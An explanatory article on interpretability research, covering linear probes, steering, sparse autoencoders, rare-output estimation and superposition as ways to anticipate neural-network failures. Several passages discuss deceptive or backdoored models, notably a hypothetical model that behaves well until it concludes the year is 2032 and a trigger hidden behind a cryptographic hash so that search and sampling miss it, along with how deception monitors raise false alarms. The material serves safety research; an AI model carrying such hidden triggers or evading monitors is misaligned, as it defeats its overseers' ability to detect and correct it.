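# Interpreting the latent representations that neural networks learn in training, and using them to anticipate failures

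## What latent representations are and how they are read

A latent representation is a pattern of activity inside a trained neural network that encodes something about its input or its next step. These patterns emerge from training rather than being written by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does well on examples. Interpretability is the field that tries to read the resulting patterns, and most of its current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Because the patterns determine how a network behaves on untested inputs, many researchers hope that reading them will catch failures that ordinary testing misses.

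The tools for reading latent representations are fairly new. Researchers were fitting simple classifiers to networks' internal activations by 2017. They first applied sparse autoencoders, now one of the main tools, to language models in 2023, according to *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for the method.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does a fixed kind of arithmetic using weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one position in the text is called an activation. A list of n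 numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and most methods for reading activations use the geometry of that space.

Layers in a transformer don't replace the list they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: each layer reads from it and adds its own result back in. After layer ℓ the stream at one position is

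h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

where e is the token's starting vector and each o is what one layer added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Because everything is a sum, no single entry in the list is special. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get identical behavior. So researchers usually look for directions instead. They use the word "feature" for a property that the network represents, typically as a direction. The stream has limited space for features, since a single feed-forward layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks fit features into this limited space by giving them overlapping directions.

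Position matters as well as depth. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains that a mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on earlier positions but never on later ones, and that the model's answer comes from the last position after the final layer. Anyone who wants to know how a model encodes a whole statement therefore has to read the state at the statement's end or later.

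### How training shapes them

Training begins with random weights. The network predicts the next token of some text, and a formula, the loss, measures how badly it did: L = −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Calculus then yields the gradient, which tells how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and every weight takes a small step downhill:

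w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Training repeats this update over trillions of tokens. The rule has no term for truth, French or deception. If encoding the language of a sentence lowers the loss, training tends to move the weights toward encoding it, in whatever form the updates happen to reach. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the resulting strategies arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers."

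A commercial model goes through several rounds of training, and companies rarely publish the details. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes them for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the training was pretraining, which ran next-token prediction over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on a further 100 billion tokens concentrated on areas such as math and code, and on another 50 or 100 billion to learn to handle long documents. Post-training began with supervised fine-tuning on example answers (fine-tuning is any further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset). Preference tuning then moved the models toward the better of two answers. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the models produced their own answers, and training adjusted their weights to favor the answers that earned a reward. For the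 32-billion-parameter version, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

The team also released its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Researchers can run the same measurement on each checkpoint to see how a representation forms. The Bau Lab, a research group that teaches these methods, recommends spacing checkpoints logarithmically, so that a few of them cover both the early steps, when the model changes quickly, and the later ones, when it changes slowly.

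### Probes and differences of means

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations. Take texts that people have labeled for the property, say true and false statements, record the activation h for each, and fit a list of weights w and an offset b so that

p = σ(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Logistic regression is the usual way of fitting w. The probe then has to prove itself on statements that played no part in the fitting.

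An even simpler reader skips the fitting. Average the activations of each class and subtract:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

This is the difference-of-means direction. Suppose a network has activations of only two numbers. Two true statements give (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two false ones give (0, 2) and (2, 4). The class means are (5, 2) and (1, 3), so their difference is d = (4, −1). An activation's score is its dot product with d. The midpoint between the means, (3, 2.5), scores 4 × 3 − 2.5 = 9.5, and activations that score higher are classified as true. This classifies all four statements correctly, since the true ones score 15 and 21 and the false ones −2 and 4. A fifth statement, at (4, 5), scores 16 − 5 = 11, so it is classified as true.

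Within each class the two points differ by (2, 2), so movement along that diagonal seems unrelated to truth. A reader that discounts it would use the direction (1, −1), which separates the classes more cleanly: both true statements score 3 and both false ones score −2, so the cutoff is 0.5. The fifth statement scores −1 on this direction, which changes its verdict to "false." Logistic regression, run long enough on the four points, also converges to the direction (1, −1). The general formula for such a direction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where the matrix Σ records how the activations spread within each class. When Σ has no inverse, as here, one first adds a small constant to its diagonal.

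We cannot tell from four points which verdict is right. The same problem arises with real activations, which have thousands of dimensions and often only a few thousand labeled examples. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach equal accuracy while picking out different directions.

### Scoring a detector

A probe produces a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which that score sets off an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of bad cases that don't. Raising the cutoff lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate.

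AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a cutoff. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The four statements above form four true–false pairs. Both directions rank every pair correctly, so each has an AUROC of 1, even though they disagree about the fifth statement. If a direction had ranked one pair incorrectly, its AUROC would be 0.75.

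When failures are rare, a monitor with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose ten of 100,000 conversations are deceptive, and a monitor has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. It catches nine of the ten but also flags about 1,000 conversations that aren't deceptive, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

### Changing an activation to see what happens

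Probing only observes. To find out whether a direction matters to the network's behavior, researchers edit activations while the model runs. Steering adds a chosen vector v with strength α:

h′ = h + αv

In the toy example, adding (4, −1) to the average false statement at (1, 3) carries it to (5, 2), exactly the average true one. Ablation removes a direction instead. With d scaled to length 1 and μ the mean over all the data,

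h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d) d

Both class means then land on the same spot, (3, 2.5), and the difference between them is gone.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested both edits on the language a model writes in, which is harmless and easy to score. Steering a small Qwen model toward Chinese at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters in its output from almost zero to 99.4%. A random vector of the same length, used as a control because a large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes, raised it to only 2.7%. The ablation results were less clear. On prompts where the model normally produced 89% Chinese characters, erasing the direction in the early and middle layers had almost no effect, while erasing it at the final layer cut the share to about 18%. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English and does not go as far as calling the direction strictly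 necessary. Steering also reduced the model's accuracy on 200 easy science questions, from 92% to 80.5% under moderate steering. Under strong steering, the model always wrote in Chinese and never gave a valid answer.

The direction that detects a property best is often not the one that steers it best. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares a graded series of directions in three models, from a spread-adjusted probe like (1, −1) to the plain difference of means, with each disturbing unrelated text equally. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, however, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the difference of means' steering effect. For sentiment, the gap in steering nearly vanished.

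The toy example suggests why. A probe tuned to ignore noise doesn't point from the average false statement to the average true one, so adding any amount of (1, −1) to the first never produces the second. Marks and Tegmark found a similar result in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They tried to make LLaMA-2 models treat false statements as true, and scored the effect from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch). With directions learned from statements about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, so the advantage of the difference of means may depend on the model.

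### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and differences of means need labels, which means someone must already suspect what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, write it out in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

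f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In this formula σ is a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary direction, and the matching entry of f tells how strongly it is present. Training minimizes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second sums the sizes of the entries in f, which penalizes using many of them, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without it, the SAE could reconstruct activations from a dense mix of entries that is as hard to read as the original activations. He et al. use a variant that counts the nonzero entries rather than summing their sizes. Their dictionaries for one small Qwen model hold about 16,000 or 65,000 directions, with target averages of 80 or 160 active at a time.

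The output is a numbered list of unlabeled entries. A person, or more usually another language model, reads the texts on which an entry is most active and writes a label for it.

### Correlation, cause and the right name

"The model has a deception feature" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs.

At its weakest, the claim that a network represents deception means only that some direction in its activations correlates with deception. A probe can establish this correlation, but the network may not use the direction. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, but ablating the direction that encoded depth barely affected performance. Blocking attention from a closing bracket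 to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. However, further interventions suggested that the attention step does draw on the depth information.

A stronger claim is that changing the direction changes the behavior. Showing this requires steering or ablation with proper controls, such as random vectors or untrained networks. Controls are needed because a method that optimizes for an effect can create one. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, recall that a popular method for finding causally effective directions also finds them in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

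Neither result proves that the name is correct. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction from text labeled only as likely or unlikely. It did worse than chance at detecting truth on some datasets, yet it steered the 13-billion-parameter model's true-or-false judgments with a score of 0.70. They also concede that their statements are too simple and uncontroversial to separate "true" from "commonly believed." Automatic labels are even less reliable. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes an SAE feature that responds to phrases such as "rather than" but had a label about technical terms.

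Of the three, the name is the hardest to check, because it has to hold in cases that its author did not think of. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, tested existing deception probes on such cases: open sarcasm, games that call for only wrong answers, and actors' lines for the model to recite. The probes often raised false alarms because they had detected statements that were false or sounded false, not the intent to deceive that their label implies.

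### Explaining, detecting and forecasting

Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse-engineering models would help explain known safety problems, identify new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models not yet built. People often fail to distinguish these goals, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Laubrock asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes on the activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked them backwards. Laubrock then swapped layers and activations between versions to trace how post-training had changed the answers. In the two models with a checkpoint for every stage, the change arose during supervised fine-tuning. Such an explanation is useful for planning a repair, but it comes after the failure. Laubrock already knew that the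 models failed and what the right answer was for every text.

In detection, a monitor scores each activation while the model runs and raises an alarm if the score suggests a failure. The monitor is judged by its error rates on new cases. It doesn't require an explanation of why the failure occurs, but it usually needs past examples to learn from.

A forecast must be recorded before the failure appears, but the lead time can be only seconds. Sadeghi and Becker read activations at the end of a trivia question, before the model had produced a word, to predict whether any of six attempts would be correct. When they included questions the models declined to answer, their probe predicted this better in all three models than a measure of the model's uncertainty about its first token. The probe was no better than that measure at distinguishing confident errors from uncertain ones. Longer-range forecasts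 would use a checkpoint to predict the finished model's behavior, or a fine-tuning dataset to predict the behavior it will produce.

The longer kind of forecast is easy to fake in hindsight, because among 65,000 dictionary entries, a few will track almost any known failure. A forecaster has to name the feature, the cutoff and the outcome in advance, and then count the false alarms. Sadeghi and Becker followed a similar rule in their steering experiments, which required a direction between the two ends of their series to beat the difference of means by 10%. For truthfulness, the best direction beat it by 9.6%, so they recorded a failure.

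## Why passing tests does not show what a model has learned

A test checks a model's outputs on a sample of inputs, and the tester assumes that the model will do about as well on the rest. This assumption can be wrong because two models that agree on every test input may still disagree on others, or because a model fails too rarely for a test of practical size to catch. The weights that will produce the failure are already in place when the model passes, which is the theoretical case for examining the model's internals.

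### Many solutions to the same data

In the toy example of the previous section, two directions classified all four statements correctly but gave different answers for a fifth. Whole networks have the same problem. Training data rule out some networks but leave many that score equally well, and these can behave differently when the inputs change. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification.

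Curve fitting has the same problem in a form that is easy to check. Suppose the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x fits them perfectly, and so does

y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2)

for any value of c, because the extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the line gives 3, while the curve with c = 1 gives 9. Holding back some data as a test, the usual safeguard, doesn't separate the two if the held-back points also lie at 0, 1 and 2. Reading the formula does. Trying x = 3 would also work, but a language model has an astronomical number of possible inputs, and nobody knows which of them will turn out to be the x = 3.

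### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs the pixel's color. The finished image therefore shows the network's output for every input in its domain. Each internal neuron also has a value at every pixel, so people can view it as an image too.

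One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose the parents of the next generation, with no fixed target. One line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted that network into a standard layered form, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel. The retrained network's picture looks the same as the original.

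The two networks differ greatly inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers of what looks like patchwork. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the bred network, some changes opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. Varying single weights in the copy only smeared the picture.

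Kumar and colleagues call the copy's condition a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network splits one concept, such as the shape shared by both halves of a face, into disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that things that should vary independently interfere with each other. The contrast with the original network remained when they used another set of axes and when they moved the weights in random directions. These checks matter because rotating the whole activation space can hide a tidy structure at the level of individual neurons without changing the network's behavior. The contrast also held for two other Picbreeder images.

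Networks that behave identically can still differ internally. The skull networks are unusual evidence about future failures, though, because they agree on every pixel, so no input in that domain will ever expose the difference. It appears only when someone changes the weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) likewise describes fractured representations in terms of two networks that can match on observed data and disagree under intervention. The demonstration is therefore most relevant to further training, since fine-tuning changes the weights. Kumar and colleagues also expect fractured networks to generalize badly wherever training data are sparse, because a rule learned in pieces applies only to cases that one of the pieces covers. This is plausible, but the skull networks don't test it.

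The evidence from large models is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong in all three. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence that the model used different mechanisms for the two sums. But they inferred this from outputs alone, even though their paper is about how little outputs reveal. A single adding mechanism that received less reliable inputs for the animals could have failed in the same way. GPT-4 answered correctly, and they can't tell whether it had learned a single way to add or had just seen more examples. Their better evidence comes from studies that examined models' internals. In one, a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello turned out to track the board with a large collection of narrow rules.

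The paper acknowledges that its findings may not carry over to large models. The network trained to copy the skull learned only one picture, and a network that had to draw trillions of skulls might have learned symmetry on its own. Transformers also differ from the simple networks used in the experiment. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the disorder, since Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm also produced bloated networks when earlier researchers gave it a fixed target image. The skulls show that a network can score perfectly and still be disorderly inside, but they don't show how disorderly large models are.

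### Failures too rare to sample

If a model passes N random tests without failing, one can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/N. A million clean tests rule out rates above roughly three in a million and leave everything smaller open. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task of measuring such rates low probability estimation. It starts with a distribution of inputs D, a model M, and a checker C that returns 1 for a bad output and 0 for any other. The task is to estimate

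p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D,

when p is too small for random sampling. Such small rates matter because a deployed model may process far more inputs than its testers ever tried, and because a change in the inputs can make a rare failure common. People who write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, bring about such a change on purpose.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of making AI systems safe, gives an example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

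10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

To see it happen even once, a tester would need about 10¹⁸ samples. At a billion samples a second, that takes about 32 years. A tester who knows from the model's structure that the conditions are independent can instead estimate each one separately, with about a million samples apiece, and multiply. That comes to about three million samples altogether. (A million samples catch a one-in-a-million event only about once, so these are rough estimates. A hundred times as many would be more comfortable, and still trivial next to 10¹⁸.)

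The estimate needs fewer samples only because the conditions are known to be independent. If the three always occurred together, each would still appear once in a million samples, but the probability of a catastrophe would also be one in a million. Someone who merely assumed independence would confidently underestimate that probability by a factor of a trillion.

In a talk called *Low probability estimation* (2025), Jacob Hilton of ARC described the kind of failure that worries the group most. A model could look for clues about the date and behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the failure, testers would have to forge documents that appear to come from 2032, and a capable model might notice the inconsistencies. With a good method for estimating low probabilities, they could instead randomize the details they can't guess, such as the president's name, and estimate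 how probable the bad behavior is across all the resulting documents, without having to find one that triggers it.

When an audience member asked how anyone would find a distribution that contains the trigger, Hilton suggested randomizing the details of the documents. The hope is that, with enough details randomized, at least a few documents would convince the model. If none would, D gives the trigger no weight, and the correct estimate is zero, which is falsely reassuring.

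### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions of simple inputs, such as strings of random English words, and treated the model's choice of a particular next token as the rare event. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimator only 65,536 model runs.

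Two of the estimators used importance sampling. They drew inputs from an altered distribution q that makes the target token more likely, and weighted each input that produced the token by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. If q makes an input a thousand times more likely, that input gets a weight of one thousandth.

Another estimator, quadratic logit decomposition, worked from activations and didn't need to find an input that produces the target token. It recorded the model's final activation on 65,536 random inputs and split each activation into a component along a chosen direction and a remainder. It then combined every component with every remainder, which gave about 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and counted how many of them would produce the target token. This method works to the extent that the two parts are independent.

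Both versions of importance sampling beat the activation method, which in turn beat naive sampling. A year later, Hilton still described methods that treat the model as a black box as ahead. This somewhat weakens the case for examining a model's internals, although both versions of importance sampling did use gradients, which depend on the model's weights.

Wu and Hilton persist with methods that don't rely on search because search can't always work. For example, a model might compute SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate. The function behaves as if it were random, so each output should come up about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries. A model could hide a trigger behind such a function, and a search would then estimate the trigger's probability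 as zero.

Search already returns zero quite often on the small transformers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton's scoring couldn't handle estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's outputs using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates and added a new estimator that works on the final activations. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as nine successive one-in-ten steps have a combined probability of one in a billion. At each step it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and shifts the copies slightly.

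When the scoring treated over- and underestimates about equally, this estimator came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. The ranking therefore depends on which errors matter more to the user, and the win for importance sampling looks less secure than it did in 2024. The new estimator draws activations from a fitted distribution, and some of its estimates were far too low where the fit was poor in the tails, most visibly on strings of hexadecimal characters.

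### The matching sampling principle

ARC has since turned to a more theoretical goal. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that wherever random sampling can estimate a network's average output, some "mechanistic" method can do at least as well in the same computing time. The method may use a short piece of advice about the network, written π, which is at most about as long as the network's own list of weights θ. If G is the method's estimate, the conjecture requires

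E_c[(G − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

in roughly the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the squared error one would expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples. The letter c stands for a context that varies from question to question. Without it, π could just contain the answer. ARC asks only for a match because some networks have no structure to exploit. It expects a method that never loses to sampling to win by a wide margin on trained networks, which have plenty.

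ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic," but the idea is that an estimate must follow from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, which is nearly zero for large n, because the tests change the estimate only for those 100 inputs. If the network really does output 1 everywhere, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may give 1 once it has that explanation.

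If a model misbehaves only when the date is 2032 or later, its good behavior on 100 earlier inputs, or on a billion, is no reason to expect good behavior on the rest.

An explanation in this sense is input for an algorithm, so it might be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people. ARC differs here from most interpretability researchers, who want explanations that a human can understand.

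### Where the calculation works

ARC has met its own standard for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. These are stacks of layers in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The task is to estimate the network's average output over Gaussian noise inputs for one particular set of weights, without running the network on any input.

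Their method tracks the distribution of activations from layer to layer using summary numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero.

If a neuron has weights 3 and 4 on two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1, its weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The ReLU activation function then replaces negative values with zero. If the weighted sum is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the average after this step is s/√(2π), which is about 1.99 here. This calculation requires no sampling. But the output has no negative values, so it is no longer Gaussian, and an accurate estimate for later layers also needs some of the higher-order cumulants.

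The method cannot keep all of them, so it stops at a chosen order, between one and four in the experiments. A layer of 256 neurons has 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, fourth-order entries, many of them duplicates, and each further order multiplies the count by 256. Stopping there does little harm in a wide random network, because each neuron adds up many small contributions and such sums are close to Gaussian.

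Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a sufficiently small error with less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments at width 256, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the highest order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because ARC hasn't optimized the code.

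The method does best on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the average output became the probability of crossing that threshold. With a computing budget equal to about 5,700 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. With the same budget, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,700.

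### Trained networks are harder

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. All networks start out random, so an estimator that works at the start might keep working if it were updated at every training step. Nobody has worked out how to do that update. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the current method discards them. A learned trigger that requires several unusual conditions at once would presumably show up in those cumulants.

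ARC therefore wants to record structure while training adds it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, describes an algorithm that would monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it enters the weights. The algorithm would turn these records into advice for an estimator, which would calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that probability. ARC conjectures that the recording can be done with no more computation than the training itself, so the whole process would take about twice as much computation as training alone.

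The reason to study a network during training, and not only afterward, comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can extract anything from the finished code beyond what the program outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but a record of its training might still help. This is a worst-case argument, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary training scrambles weights so well. Other researchers study saved checkpoints with the more modest aim of seeing when abilities form.

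ARC acknowledges that it has no catalog of the kinds of structure that training can produce, no settled way to write them down, and no nontrivial example that it fully understands. It says that good toy examples would be a big win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag." The estimator also has to handle real user inputs, which nobody can specify by formula, and someone has to define "catastrophe" precisely enough to compute.

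ARC has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of toy networks that includes some it is stuck on. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. One has ten parameters, handles lists of two numbers, and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC derived that error rate from the weights with a handful of operations, whereas estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. ARC considers a 32-parameter network for lists of three numbers more or less understood.

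The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far except for the latest entry, and others leave out a different entry. Those ideas were enough to build a network by hand that scores 99%. But most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections that ARC couldn't untangle, and it couldn't turn its partial account into an estimate of the 95.3% that competes with running the network. ARC has posed this as an open challenge. The Olmo 3 model from the previous section, with 32 billion parameters, has about 74 million times as many.

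ARC's standard is harsh. An account that covers five neurons out of 16 could still help a monitor catch some failures. But an incomplete account can't rule out a failure, because the failure may be in the part that nobody has explained.

### Interpretations can fail on new inputs too

ARC's rule against extending observed patterns also applies inside the network. If the activations of a neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 8 rise and fall together on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimate cannot rely on them doing so on other inputs. Most of the tools in the previous section break this rule, because people use a sample of inputs to fit them and to label what the tools find. Applying them to a new kind of input is extrapolation, just as trusting a test score is.

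Underspecification therefore affects interpretations as well as models. The deception probes that raised false alarms over open sarcasm had evidently learned a direction that represents something other than deception. The problem is worse for the model with the 2032 trigger. If no sampled input set off the trigger, the data contain none of the activations that go with it, and a sparse autoencoder trained on those data may have no feature for it.

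An interpretation derived from a model's weights would not depend on a sample of inputs, but nobody has derived one for a trained language model. Until someone does, we can trust an interpretation, like a model, only if it is also correct for inputs unlike those it was based on. Researchers have begun to measure how often interpretations meet this standard.

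## How networks arrange concepts, and the dispute over superposition

Anticipating a failure from a network's activations requires knowing what to look for in them. The obvious unit to examine is the neuron, a single entry in the list of numbers inside a feed-forward layer, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one kind of thing. Early studies of the image-recognition model InceptionV1 found one that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. For several years, most researchers took polysemantic neurons as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together, so they trained sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts. In October 2026, one of the people who had published the early evidence argued that the field had misread it. The dispute matters for forecasting because it bears on whether anyone could list everything a network represents.

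### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and represents several at once by adding them up. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the activation as

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is a feature's direction and each x tells how strongly that feature is present. The best-known example comes from the vectors that represent single words. Take the vector for "king," subtract "man," add "woman," and the result is close to "queen," as if the vectors had one component for gender and another for royalty.

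A network may need many layers of complicated arithmetic to work out whether a feature is present, but the hypothesis concerns only how it stores the result. Storing the result as a direction is convenient because a later layer can read it with a single dot product, as a linear probe does.

A feature's direction doesn't have to line up with a neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network represents "cat" as (1, 1) and "car" as (1, −1). The first neuron responds to both, so it looks polysemantic, even though the two directions are perpendicular and fit within the layer's two dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition more narrowly, as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore don't prove superposition.

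### How many directions fit

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all exactly perpendicular. If they only have to be nearly perpendicular, it has room for far more. Two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000. The chance that the dot product is larger than some tolerance ε, ignoring its sign, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). N directions make fewer than N²/2 pairs, so a set in which every pair stays within the tolerance must exist as long as

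N < e^(dε²/4)

With ε = 0.1, every pair of directions is within six degrees of a right angle. At that tolerance, a space of 5,000 dimensions can hold at least 268,000 directions, and one of 10,000 dimensions at least 72 billion.

Storing that many features is useful only if later layers can detect which ones are present. Suppose k features with random directions in d dimensions are active at strength 1. A layer that reads an inactive feature should get zero, but it gets the sum of k small dot products, which typically has a magnitude of about √(k/d). This false reading is called interference. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 active features, it is about 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from 1. With 2,500 active features, it is about 0.5, and the readings become unreliable.

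A network can store an enormous number of features, but only a limited number can be active at once. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Many concepts are sparse. For example, few sentences have anything to do with chess.

### Two features in one number

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. Their toy model compresses n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the originals:

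h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest case has two equally important features and a single number, h, to store them in. The network can store just one feature, say x₁, by setting h = x₁. Its best guess for x₂ is then always the average. Alternatively, it can store both features in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂, and read x₁ from positive values and x₂ from negative ones. If the features are (0.8, 0), then h = 0.8 and the output is (0.8, 0), which is exactly right. If they are (0.8, 0.5), then h = 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0), so both features are off by 0.5.

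Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active. The expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 if the network drops one of the two features, and p²/3 if it stores both with b = 0.

| Chance that each feature is active | Loss with one feature dropped | Loss with both stored |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing causes errors only when both features are active, which is very unlikely when each one is rare. With these weights, sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7. This advantage also depends on the ReLU. Without it, the input (0.8, 0) would produce (0.8, −0.8), and a linear version of the model never does better than keeping the m most important features.

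Larger versions behave the same way. With 20 features and five dimensions, the trained network kept only the five most important features when all 20 were always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and then in more complicated arrangements. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

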